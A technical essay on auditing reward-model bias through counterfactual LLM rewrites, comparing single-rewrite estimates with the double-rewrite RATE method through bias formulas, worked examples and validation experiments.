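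Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, measured this kind of confusion with 2,000 tasks in which a model has to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle a text that contains a question or an instruction. On rewriting, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0 out of 1 when the text was a story summary followed by a question about it, and 0.81 when the text was a mathematics problem. Explicit warnings helped, but none of the three they tried eliminated the confusion.

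Training can help more. In *VWEN* (2026), some small models for paraphrasing Vietnamese answered 16–26% of the questions they were supposed to rephrase, but less than 1% when the training data included paraphrased questions. An automatic check for equivalent meaning passed 60–68% of the outputs that had turned a question into a statement, so a study relying on such a check would have kept most of them.

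Van Nuenen's results suggest that unrequested changes are systematic, and that a larger sample would not average out their effect on the score as it would if they were random and raised the score as often as they lowered it. The pattern of changes was almost the same at three settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's output is. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites to correct biased reward models. It reserves one component of its method for changes that rewrites share whatever the attribute, which keeps their effect separate from that of length or confidence.

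### Rewriting there and back

Although the rewrite error itself is out of reach, researchers can look for signs of it by rewriting twice. Take a response with the attribute, have the rewriter remove it, then have the rewriter put it back. The original and the twice-rewritten version now both have the attribute. If the rewriter changed nothing else, they should get the same score, so the round-trip gap

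$$R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(x, y)$$

should be zero. For responses that lack the attribute, the 0 and the 1 trade places. Reber and colleagues credit the idea to Nikolaos Ignatiadis, who suggested it as a test of whether rewrites really are perfect counterfactuals.

GPT-4o's rewrites changed more than sentiment. In the sentiment experiment on HH-RLHF, GPT-4o rewrote responses to flip their sentiment and then rewrote them to flip it back. ArmoRM's scores for these twice-rewritten responses had a visibly different distribution from its scores for the originals. Of the ten examples that Reber and colleagues print from this experiment, six scored lower after the two rewrites and four scored higher, so the shift was not simply a reward for polish.

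The largest drop among the ten, from 0.100 to 0.051, comes mainly from a wrong label. The original is labeled negative, but it calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. GPT-4o's first rewrite changed "great" to "wonderful", and its rewrite back changed that to "disappointing". A round-trip gap shows that something went wrong, but finding the cause still requires reading the texts.

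On ELI5, the attribute was length. GPT-4o's longer version of an answer about solid-state drives scored 0.040 points higher than the original. After GPT-4o shortened it again, the answer still scored 0.029 points higher than the original, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the answer being long.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used round trips to test 19 models on much harder edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it back. After one round trip, GPT-4o's documents scored an average of 45.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 94.3 for GPT-5.4 and 96.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Current rewriters therefore probably damage content far less than the one used for the RATE results. But the scoring deliberately ignores wording changes that preserve meaning, and those changes may still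 affect a reward model's scores.

A gap of zero can also hide large errors, because the second rewrite may undo an off-target change that the first one made. In the answer about a criminal justice degree, GPT-4o's first rewrite changed "able" to "unable", which made the answer useless. Its second rewrite restored a favorable description, and the score ended at 0.109, close to where it had started.

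A rewriter that changes nothing also passes the round-trip test. Reber and colleagues took a response about Jesus talking to a woman at a well and asked GPT-4o to make it less helpful, then more helpful again. All three versions scored 0.15391, almost certainly because GPT-4o returned the text unchanged. The round-trip gap is zero, but the rewrite error is as large as the whole effect the study set out to measure. Laban and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their test, which works only if models actually attempt the edit.

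The comparison also can't detect changes that don't affect the reward model's scores. These changes don't matter in an audit of that reward model, but they may affect another model's scores, so researchers need to repeat the comparison for every reward model they study. They should also check the score gap for each response as well as the two distributions, because the distributions may look much the same even if half of the responses gain a point and the other half lose one.

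### The bias of the single-rewrite estimator

The definition of the rewrite error shows what it does to the estimate. Every rewrite's score equals the perfect counterfactual's score plus $\varepsilon$. For a response that has the attribute, the original is $y(1)$ and the rewrite stands in for $y(0)$, so

$$\tilde\tau = R(x, y(1)) - \big[R(x, y(0)) + \varepsilon\big] = \tau - \varepsilon$$

For a response that lacks the attribute, the rewrite stands in for $y(1)$:

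$$\tilde\tau = \big[R(x, y(1)) + \varepsilon\big] - R(x, y(0)) = \tau + \varepsilon$$

The sign flips because the rewrite is on a different side of the subtraction. Let $b_1$ be the average rewrite error for responses that have the attribute, and $b_0$ the average for those that lack it. The estimate of the ATT is then off by $-b_1$, and the estimate of the ATU by $+b_0$. If a share $p$ of the responses has the attribute, weighting the two gives

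$$\text{bias of the ATE} = (1-p)\,b_0 - p\,b_1$$

The reward model from earlier subtracts two points for typos and ignores sentiment. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, all the positive ones have typos, none of the negative ones do, and the rewriter corrects every typo. Rewriting a positive review then adds two points because it removes the typos, while rewriting a negative one adds nothing, so $b_1 = 2$, $b_0 = 0$ and the bias is −1. The estimated effect of positive sentiment would be −1, when the true effect is zero. The naive estimate would be worse, at −2.

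| Share with the attribute ($p$) | $b_1$ | $b_0$ | Bias of ATT | Bias of ATU | Bias of ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | +2 | 0 |

In the second row, the rewriter adds half a point to the score of everything it rewrites, and the errors cancel in the ATE only because the dataset is balanced. With the same rewriter and reward model, the bias is +0.3 in the third row, where only a fifth of the responses have the attribute. The errors also cancel in the fourth row, but only because the rarer group happens to have an error four times as large. In both the second and fourth rows, the ATT and the ATU are still wrong, in opposite directions. If the true effect were 0.2 for every response, the estimates in the second row would be −0.3 for the ATT and 0.7 for the ATU,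 and researchers might conclude that the reward model treats adding and removing the attribute very differently.

Eight randomly chosen ELI5 examples printed by Reber and colleagues suggest that real errors need not cancel. After the round trip, all four short answers scored higher, by 0.025 on average, while the four long ones scored 0.009 lower on average. If the first rewrite caused these changes and the second added nothing, then $b_0 = 0.025$ and $b_1 = -0.009$, and with half of the answers in each group the bias is about +0.017. The single-rewrite estimate for the same eight answers is 0.019, so nearly all of it would be rewrite error. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length, but the full experiment also suggests that the errors don't cancel, since its single-rewrite estimates differed drastically from those of double rewriting, which sends both arms through the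 rewriter.

A study that only adds attributes, as Wang and colleagues did for most of the attributes they tested, has no second group whose errors could offset those of the first, so its estimate of the ATU is off by the full $b_0$. If rewriting alone raises scores by 0.3 points, every attribute will seem to raise scores by 0.3 points more than it does, and the reward model will seem biased toward attributes that have no effect.

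## Double rewriting: how errors cancel and when they do not

The single-rewrite estimator compares the score of an original response with the score of its rewrite, so the difference also includes the effect of any other changes the rewriter makes. Reber and colleagues address this with RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which doesn't use the original's score. They have GPT-4o rewrite each response to switch the attribute, then rewrite the result to switch it back, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. If GPT-4o tidies the layout of everything it rewrites, both texts are tidy and the effect of the tidying cancels out.

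### The estimator

A response that has the attribute loses it in the first rewrite and regains it in the second. A response that lacks the attribute gains it and then loses it. In both cases, RATE takes the score of the rewrite with the attribute minus the score of the rewrite without it. If $y_i'$ is the first rewrite of response $y_i$ and $y_i''$ is the second, the difference is

$$\hat\tau_i = R(x_i, y_i'') - R(x_i, y_i') \;\;\text{(original has the attribute)} \qquad\qquad \hat\tau_i = R(x_i, y_i') - R(x_i, y_i'') \;\;\text{(original lacks it)}$$

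Averaging these differences within each group gives the ATT and the ATU, and weighting the two by group size gives the ATE:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\hat\tau_i, \qquad \hat\tau_{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\hat\tau_i, \qquad \hat\tau_{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1\hat\tau_{\text{ATT}} + n_0\hat\tau_{\text{ATU}}}{n_1+n_0}$$

The same procedure works for an LLM judge. The judge compares the two rewrites directly, and the average of its verdicts is a win rate.

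In the earlier film example, every positive review had typos, the rewriter corrected them all, and the single-rewrite estimate was −1 even though the true effect was zero. With double rewriting, both versions of every review are free of typos and get the same score, so the estimate is correctly zero.

Real texts are less tidy. One ELI5 answer explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. It counts as short, so GPT-4o lengthened it first and then shortened it:

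| Version | Approximate words | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (short) | 70 | 0.11335 |
| Rewritten once (long) | 115 | 0.12670 |
| Rewritten twice (short) | 55 | 0.13770 |

The single-rewrite difference is 0.12670 − 0.11335, so length seems to raise the score by 0.013. The RATE difference is 0.12670 − 0.13770, so length seems to lower it by 0.011. One possible reason for the disagreement is that GPT-4o fixed the original's garbled clause about muscles in the first rewrite. The single-rewrite estimator counts any gain from this fix as an effect of length. RATE doesn't, because both rewrites have the fixed clause. But GPT-4o also removed a leftover link marker in the second rewrite that it had kept in the first, so the RATE pair isn't perfectly matched either.

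For the eight ELI5 answers in the previous section, the single-rewrite estimate was 0.019. RATE gives 0.002.

### Why the errors should cancel

Reber and colleagues support the method with a theorem. They treat a response as a function $Y(W, Z, \xi)$ of three kinds of features. $W$ is the target attribute, $Z$ covers the features that the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language, and $\xi$ (xi) covers those it may change without being asked, such as punctuation and word choice. The theorem rests on two assumptions.

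One is that each rewrite replaces the old $\xi$ with a fresh draw from a single distribution:

$$\text{Re}(Y(W, Z, \xi), w) \overset{d}{=} Y(w, Z, \tilde\xi), \qquad \tilde\xi \sim P_{\text{Re}}$$

The sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The distribution $P_{\text{Re}}$ depends on the rewriter, but not on what the text looked like before or whether the instruction was to add or remove the attribute. Reber and colleagues call this distribution "GPT-like" when the rewriter is GPT-4o.

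The other assumption is that the score is a sum:

$$R(X, Y) = g(X, W, Z) + h(X, \xi)$$

Here $g$ is the part of the score that comes from the attribute and the fixed features, and $h$ is the part that comes from the features the rewriter may change. The attribute's effect can depend on $Z$ and on the prompt, so lists, for example, can raise the scores of how-to answers and lower the scores of others. But the effect must not depend on punctuation, word choice or anything else in $\xi$.

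The proof is short. Take a response that has the attribute, and write it as $y = Y(1, z, v)$, where $v$ stands for its original off-target features. Let $\tilde\xi$ be the draw from the first rewrite and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ the draw from the second. The expected RATE difference is

$$\big(g(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}[h(x,\tilde{\tilde\xi})]\big) - \big(g(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}[h(x,\tilde\xi)]\big) = g(x,1,z) - g(x,0,z)$$

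The two expectations cancel because both draws come from the same distribution. The result equals the true effect for this response, because the perfect counterfactual would keep the original features $v$, and $h(x, v)$ would then cancel in the same way:

$$R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0)) = g(x,1,z) - g(x,0,z)$$

So the RATE difference is right on average for each response that has the attribute, which makes the ATT estimate unbiased. The same argument with the order reversed applies to the ATU, and the ATE is a weighted average of the two. If the scores are also bounded and the $n$ responses are independent draws from a population that contains both groups, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling $n$ halves it.

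Reber and colleagues note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof only needs the rewriter to leave the off-target features worth the same number of points, on average, in both arms.

The assumption that the rewriter draws off-target features afresh each time is not literally true. When GPT-4o rewrote a review that Reber and colleagues had filled with typos, it left most of the typos in both rewrites. A fresh draw of GPT-like spelling would have removed them. The typos still cancel, because both rewrites contain the same ones. Another answer opened with "Alright" and praised a seafood soup. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Certainly!" when making the answer positive, and kept "Certainly!" when making it negative again. An off-target change that persists cancels just as well as one drawn afresh. Errors arise only from changes that affect one rewrite more than the other.

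### When adding and removing leave different marks

Suppose that rewriting towards the attribute leaves off-target features worth $m_1$ points on average, and rewriting away from it leaves features worth $m_0$. For responses that started with the attribute, the version with it comes from a rewrite towards it, and the version without it comes from a rewrite away from it. The same is true of responses that started without it. Every RATE difference is therefore

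$$\hat\tau = \tau + m_1 - m_0$$

on average, and the ATT, the ATU and the ATE are all off by $m_1 - m_0$. If GPT-4o adds exclamation marks worth 0.2 points when it makes a text positive, and stiff phrasing worth −0.1 points when it makes one negative, RATE overstates the effect of positive sentiment by 0.3 points. A balanced sample doesn't help and neither does a larger one. The gap between the ATT and the ATU stays correct, so comparing them gives no warning.

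It can also be hard to say whether this is an error. If the rewriter adds exclamation marks every time it makes a text positive, researchers can't separate the effect of the exclamation marks on the scores from the effect of positivity. They have to decide whether enthusiastic punctuation is part of what they meant by "positive".

Some evidence suggests that a rewriter pulls texts towards one style. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how people and three language models revised the same essay drafts. People's revisions shifted the essays' meaning slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions shifted it further and consistently in one direction. But the models were all given a general request to revise, whereas RATE gives the rewriter two opposite requests. A consistent shift under one instruction doesn't show that the side effects match under both of RATE's.

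The clearest failures come from attributes the rewriter can remove but not put back. One HelpSteer prompt asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response lists five, with artists and chart positions. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." For the second rewrite, it received only that sentence, without the prompt or the original list. It added "Of course!" and a remark that the user might enjoy exploring the songs, but still named none. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The single-rewrite difference is therefore 0.043, while the RATE difference, which compares the two rewrites, is 0.009.

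In the model behind the theorem, the song list must be either part of the helpfulness, which the second rewrite then failed to restore, or one of the fixed features, which the first rewrite should not have changed.

Reber and colleagues report scores for seven other helpful responses from the same experiment. The average single-rewrite difference for these responses is 0.038, and the average RATE difference is almost zero. One response summarised treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." and, when asked to make that more helpful, asked for more details about pills. Seven responses are too few to estimate the ATT, but the single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth for texts like these, because the original differs from the first rewrite mostly in its helpful content. If the rewriter were given the prompt, it could at least write a new list of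 songs.

A milder version of the problem occurs when the second rewrite changes the attribute by a different amount than the first. The stretching answer grew by about 45 words in the first rewrite and then shrank by about 60, so RATE measured the effect of a larger change in length than the single rewrite did. A film review with a positive label praised the acting but called the plot a jumble of subplots. After GPT-4o had made it negative and then positive again, the review called the plot a "masterful blend" and highly recommended the film. RATE compares positive and negative reviews that the rewriter has produced, and both may be more extreme than anything in the dataset. This made little difference here, since the single-rewrite difference was 0.0229 and the RATE difference was 0.0232.

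### When off-target features change the effect

Additivity can fail even if the rewriter behaves exactly as the theorem requires. Suppose a reward model adds one point for positive sentiment, but only when a review has no typos. If 80% of the reviews have typos, the true ATE is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. A rewriter that corrects all typos in both directions leaves both arms without typos, so RATE gives 1.

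That figure is the correct effect of sentiment on rewritten reviews. In general, if the attribute's effect depends on $\xi$, RATE averages the effect over the off-target features of the rewrites, whereas the ATE averages it over those of the originals. The two averages can differ in sign as well as size.

Errors fail to cancel only when the off-target features interact with the target attribute. A reward model might penalize typos more in an essay than in a chat, which is an interaction between $\xi$ and the fixed features $Z$. The formula for the score excludes this interaction, but the estimate is still valid when it occurs. Both arms have the same $Z$, so the off-target features still contribute equally to each, and the proof still holds with $h(X, Z, \xi)$ in place of $h(X, \xi)$.

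How much an interaction matters depends on what the estimate is for. A reward model in use mostly scores text from a chatbot in training, which may be more like GPT-4o's rewrites than like film reviews by members of the public. The effect on polished text could therefore be more useful for predicting what training will encourage, but it would be the wrong number for deciding whether the reward model scores people's own writing fairly. Repeating the study with a rewriter that has different tendencies would give some indication of whether the effect depends on $\xi$. If it doesn't, the two estimates should be about the same, provided both rewriters interpret the instruction in the same way.

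### One pass against two

RATE compares a text that has been rewritten once with one that has been rewritten twice. Suppose the second rewrite adds $d$ points to the score beyond what the first added, regardless of the attribute.

For a response that has the attribute, the twice-rewritten version comes first in the subtraction, so the difference is $\tau + d$. For a response that lacks it, the twice-rewritten version comes second, so the difference is $\tau - d$. The ATT is off by $+d$ and the ATU by $-d$. If a share $p$ of the responses has the attribute, the ATE is off by

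$$p \cdot d - (1-p)\cdot d = (2p-1)\,d$$

This error is zero in a balanced sample, where $p = 0.5$. With $d = 0.1$, it is −0.06 when a fifth of the responses have the attribute and +0.06 when four fifths do. Balancing the sample does not remove the error from the ATT or the ATU alone, and the drift still shifts the gap between them by $2d$.

The cancellation also requires $d$ to be the same in both groups. If $d$ is $d_1$ for responses that have the attribute and $d_0$ for the others, the bias of the ATE estimate is $p\,d_1 - (1-p)\,d_0$. For example, suppose half of the reviews are positive, typos lower the score of each positive review by 2 points, the negative reviews have no typos, and each pass halves the remaining penalty. The first pass then raises a positive review's score by 1 point and the second raises it by another 0.5. So $d_1 = 0.5$, $d_0 = 0$, and the ATE estimate is off by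 0.25. The single-rewrite estimate would be off by −0.5.

In this example, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATT is off by minus the effect of the first pass, while RATE's is off by plus the effect of the second. If both passes push the score in the same direction and there are no other errors, the true ATT lies between the two estimates, and the true ATU lies between its own two. The range is 0.004 to 0.029 for the four short ELI5 answers and about zero to 0.009 for the four long ones. Publishing both estimates requires no extra rewriting, because RATE already produces the first rewrites.

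### How much does a second pass add?

Several groups have studied what happens when language models repeatedly rewrite their own output, mostly out of concern about text that passes through many models. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) describes such chains in terms of attractors, which are values that a property of the text moves towards whatever its starting point.

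Their idea gives a simple way to think about $d$. Suppose a text's off-target features are worth $v$ points, the rewriter's preferred style is worth $L$, and each pass closes a fraction $a$ of the gap between them. The first pass adds $a(L-v)$ and the second adds

$$d = a(1-a)(L-v)$$

which is $1-a$ times as much as the first. If one pass takes the text 90% of the way, $d$ is a tenth of the first-pass error, and RATE removes most of the problem. If one pass takes it 10% of the way, $d$ is nine tenths of that error and double rewriting gains little, although both passes then change little anyway. At worst, when $a$ is a half, $d$ is a quarter of the whole gap. The fresh-draw assumption is the special case $a = 1$.

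Most of the evidence suggests that the first rewrite changes a human-written original more than later rewrites do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in succession. They measured how easily a model could reconstruct each version from the one that followed it. Reconstructing the human original from the first paraphrase was hard, but within a few rounds, reconstructing the previous version was about as easy as producing the next.

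Some detectors of AI-written text rely on the observation that language models make fewer edits to text from another language model than to text from a person. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses one such method. The second pass in RATE always starts from model-written text, so it should make fewer edits than the first. This difference shrinks when the originals are also model-written, as in HH-RLHF, because the first pass then makes fewer edits too.

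Fewer edits don't guarantee a small $d$. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the paraphrases settled into a cycle of two, in which each version resembled the one two steps back more than the one just before it. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on their measure of this pattern, where 1 means an exact repeat every second step. In RATE, such a cycle would put the once-rewritten and twice-rewritten texts in different halves, so if the reward model scores one half higher, $d$ isn't zero even after the drift has stopped. When the task was converting between informal and formal style, which is closer to switching an attribute on and off, the score was lower, at 0.65, so the wording continued to change considerably.

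Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) show in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that the results of repeated rephrasing also depend on how the model picks each word. When a model always picked its most probable next word, rephrasing soon ended in a fixed sentence or a short loop. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With ordinary random sampling, the same models produced many more distinct sentences over 50 rounds, and whole paragraphs rarely recurred exactly.

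Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on features that might affect a reward model's score, in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgements matched the consensus of human annotators better than the average individual annotator's did. Most of the five models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. The paper cites earlier work in which reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty, so changing how certain a response sounds could well change its score.

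Nearly all of the shift in the scientific sentences came in the first pass, as RATE requires, but the shift in the radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five. They had about three times as many hedging expressions per 100 words as the scientific sentences, which may have left more for later passes to remove. $d$ is therefore a greater concern when auditing medical answers than when auditing film reviews.

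Belem and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem with three instructions, one of which explicitly asked the models to preserve certainty. With these instructions, the models made scientific claims more certain about as often as less certain, but they still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences. Belem and colleagues see this as a limited success, because individual texts remain wrong. The result would be more encouraging for RATE, because an average effect can tolerate balanced errors in individual rewrites, at least if the reward model raises the score for errors in one direction about as much as it lowers the score for errors in the other.

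In Perez and colleagues' experiments, six models each passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. Rephrasing caused weaker drift than continuing a text or taking inspiration from it, and it largely preserved how positive the texts were. Toxicity fell to almost nothing within a few steps. Length drifted upwards with GPT-4o mini and downwards with GPT-3.5, so the sign of $d$ could depend on the rewriter. Reading difficulty hardly changed after one pass but changed dramatically over many.

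Repeated rewriting can also distort facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load damaged a car, and ended with a small car that received compensation after an explosion. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B's factual accuracy fell about four and a half times as steeply when translating through Thai as through French. A rewrite that changes only the sentiment is presumably closer to the French case.

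Better rewriters do less damage per pass, but their later passes can do as much damage as their first. In the document-editing test by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 54 points out of 100 in the first round trip and 16 in the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 and 3.3. Successive round trips used different edits, so each could damage a part that the previous one had left intact. The pattern still fits the formula for $d$, in which a rewriter that changes little per pass changes nearly as much in its second pass as in its first.

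None of these experiments tracked a reward model's score from pass to pass, and most repeated a single instruction, whereas RATE alternates between two. They make it plausible that $d$ is well below the first-pass error for short, human-written texts, but they are weaker evidence for long answers, heavily hedged ones, or originals written by a chatbot. Giving both groups equal weight is a simple precaution, since the drift then cancels if it is the same in both, although the result is an average for a balanced population, not the one in the dataset.

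### Noise and cost

Reber and colleagues describe their solution as introducing "more noise", since a second imperfect rewrite replaces an original that had no rewrite error at all. Whether the estimate really becomes noisier depends on how varied the originals are. Let $\sigma_o^2$ be the variance of the off-target part of the score among the originals, and $\sigma_r^2$ its variance among rewrites. If each rewrite is a fresh draw, the off-target features contribute

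$$\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_r^2 \;\;\text{(single rewrite)} \qquad\qquad 2\sigma_r^2 \;\;\text{(RATE)}$$

to the variance of each difference. RATE is noisier only if the rewrites vary more than the originals, and a rewriter that pulls texts towards one style should do the opposite. In the eight ELI5 examples, the single-rewrite differences have a standard deviation of 0.015 and the RATE differences one of 0.007. Part of the larger figure comes from the single-rewrite bias itself, which pushes the short and long answers apart.

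For a single response, the noise can still be larger than the effect. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on inputs transformed in 28 ways, including paraphrases meant to preserve meaning, and finds that even minor transformations can sharply reduce the models' accuracy. A RATE difference for a single answer, like the −0.011 for the stretching answer, is therefore weak evidence about that answer. The noise hardly matters in an average over a large sample. With a standard deviation of 0.007, the average over 25,000 answers would have a standard error of about 0.00005, far below the average effect of 0.002 in the eight examples.

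Researchers could reduce the noise further by setting the rewriter's temperature to zero, but this may do more harm than good. Mohamed and colleagues found that a lower temperature reduced distortion in their translation chains, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased distortion and that most of the additional changes made claims more certain.

The second round of rewriting is affordable. Reber and colleagues spent $60 on about 50,000 rewrites of 25,000 film reviews, or roughly an eighth of a cent per rewrite. They used OpenAI's batch service, which charged $1.25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $5.00 per million output tokens. The second round can't start until the first has finished, so the study takes longer. Someone with a fixed budget could instead rewrite twice as many responses once each. If the differences were equally noisy either way, this would cut the random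 error by about 30% but leave the single-rewrite bias unchanged.

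## Tests of double rewriting where the answer is known

Real rewriters and reward models don't fully satisfy the assumptions behind RATE, so researchers need to check the method on cases where they know the answer. This is hard with a real reward model, because nobody knows the true effect of length or helpfulness on its scores. Reber and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which they planted a misleading pattern in real texts. The true effect should be about zero in two of them, while in the third its size is unknown but shouldn't change as the planted pattern gets stronger.

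### Typos in reviews that start with a vowel

The target attribute in this experiment is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on a reward model's scores. Reber and colleagues added typos, such as "aws" for "was" and "yoru" for "your", only to the reviews that start with a vowel. They estimated the effect of starting with a vowel on scores from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM.

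One of these reviews scored −7.6 in its original form, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel. The two estimators give

$$\text{single rewrite: } -7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0 \qquad\qquad \text{double rewrite: } -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

The single-rewrite estimate is that starting with a vowel lowers a review's reward by two points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, such a review would lose about 88% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one. Typos probably caused this estimate, since they were in the original but in neither rewrite.

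Suppose 30% of the reviews start with a vowel and all of them behave like this one, and rewriting doesn't change the other reviews' scores. If the two groups would score the same without typos, the naive estimate is −2.0, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE is 0.3 × (−2.0) = −0.6, and the RATE estimate is 0. The experiment followed this pattern, and only double rewriting gave an estimate near zero.

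Ten reviews that Reber and colleagues print with their ArmoRM scores show the same thing on a smaller scale. The naive estimate for these ten is −0.020, and the rewriting estimates are as follows:

| Estimator | Three reviews that start with a vowel | Seven that start with a consonant | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | −0.021 | +0.003 | −0.004 |
| Double rewrite | 0.000 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

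Some of the error in the single-rewrite estimates would have occurred without any planted typos. One review that starts with a consonant has no space on either side of "(2005)". GPT-4o fixed the spacing while changing "this movie" to "A movie", and the score rose by 0.015. The second rewrite kept the corrected spacing, so the RATE difference is only 0.0004.

In three of the same ten reviews, GPT-4o failed to make the text start with a consonant when told to. It changed "In the tilte" to "In the title" and "Up until the last 20 minutes" to "Until the last 20 minutes". In a review that started with "Who", it moved "In their right mind" to the front, then left it there when told to restore the consonant. In these three cases, both rewrites start with a vowel, so RATE compares two texts that don't differ in the target attribute. If this happened in 30% of all pairs, RATE would recover only 70%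 of an effect that is the same for every review. The experiment could not detect this failure because the true effect here is about zero, so 70% of it is also about zero.

### Length, when the long reviews are the positive ones

In another experiment, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, whose score reflects how positive a review sounds. They argue that length should have a near-zero effect on this score, because an accurate sentiment classifier shouldn't score a review as more positive just because it is longer.

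They sorted film reviews into four groups (long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative) and sampled from these to make 11 datasets of about 9,150 reviews each. The first dataset contains 2,287 reviews from each group, so 50% of the positive reviews are long. This share rises by five percentage points with each dataset, until the last contains only long positive and short negative reviews. Every dataset has equal numbers of long and short reviews, and equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

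If length has no effect, the naive estimate should grow in a predictable way. Let $q$ be the share of positive reviews that are long, and $S$ the average score of positive reviews minus that of negative ones. Since $q$ is also the share of long reviews that are positive, the naive estimate is

$$\big[qS\big] - \big[(1-q)S\big] = (2q-1)\,S$$

when scores are measured from the negative average. It starts at zero, reaches half of $S$ when $q$ is 75%, and equals $S$ when $q$ is 100%. At that point, matching reviews by sentiment can't help, because the data contain no short positive or long negative reviews to match. A rewriter can still supply them by shortening the positive reviews and lengthening the negative ones.

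The naive estimate rose steeply as the correlation increased, while both rewriting estimates stayed close to zero. The double-rewrite estimate was more stable than the single-rewrite estimate, which drifted somewhat.

The drift could arise if rewriting affects positive and negative reviews differently. Suppose that any rewrite raises a negative review's score by 0.04 and doesn't change a positive review's score. In the first dataset, the average rewrite error is 0.02 for both long and short reviews, so the errors cancel. In the last dataset, all the short reviews are negative and all the long ones are positive, so the average error is 0.04 for short reviews and 0 for long ones, and the single-rewrite estimate is too high by 0.02. The RATE estimate would stay at zero if the second rewrite didn't change the score further.

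The experiment is strong evidence against the naive estimator but weaker evidence that the second rewrite helps, because a single rewrite also came close to the expected answer. DistilBERT responds mainly to sentiment, so most off-target changes that might affect a reward model, such as added headings, probably had little effect on its scores.

Reber and colleagues go too far in suggesting that RATE's stability confirms that the rewrites didn't change sentiment, the other planted attribute in this experiment. RATE would also be stable if GPT-4o changed the sentiment equally in both arms. The balance between positive and negative reviews could hide changes too. Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative language when they edited essays. If GPT-4o did this only when lengthening a review, the long versions of positive reviews would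 score too high and the long versions of negative reviews too low. With equal numbers of each, the two errors could cancel in the ATE. They would show up in the last dataset as an ATT above zero and an ATU below it.

### Helpfulness, when the helpful responses are the complex ones

The remaining experiment used HelpSteer responses, ArmoRM's scores, and helpfulness as the target attribute. Human annotators had rated each response's helpfulness and complexity on a five-point scale. Reber and colleagues again made 11 datasets, each with about 5,148 responses. The first has 1,287 responses for each combination of helpful or unhelpful and complex or simple. The last consists of 2,575 helpful complex responses and 2,575 unhelpful simple ones.

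Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but Reber and colleagues expected it to be positive and the same in all 11 datasets. The naive estimate increased as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. The double-rewrite estimate again varied less.

The ATE should be constant because half of the responses in every dataset are complex. This holds even if helpfulness matters more in complex responses than in simple ones. In that case the ATT may change, because the share of helpful responses that are complex rises from half to all. A changing ATT would not by itself indicate an error.

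Stability is weak evidence that the estimate is the right size, since an estimator that always returned half of the true effect would be just as stable. RATE may have this problem because GPT-4o often couldn't restore the helpful content it had removed from HelpSteer responses, as with the list of hit songs. If such failures are about as common in every dataset, RATE's estimates will be stable but too low.

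### What the three experiments can't show

A rewriter that returned every text unchanged would pass the tests with reviews, since both rewrites would get the same score and RATE would be exactly zero. In the helpfulness test, its estimate would stay constant at zero, and it would fail only because the effect should be positive. So the experiments show that RATE can avoid finding nonexistent effects, but not that it measures real ones correctly.

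Errors are easier to tolerate when the true effect is large. *VoirDire* argues that checks on rewrites don't have to eliminate every error, as long as the errors are small relative to the change the rewriter was asked to make. An experiment with a true effect of zero can't measure that ratio.

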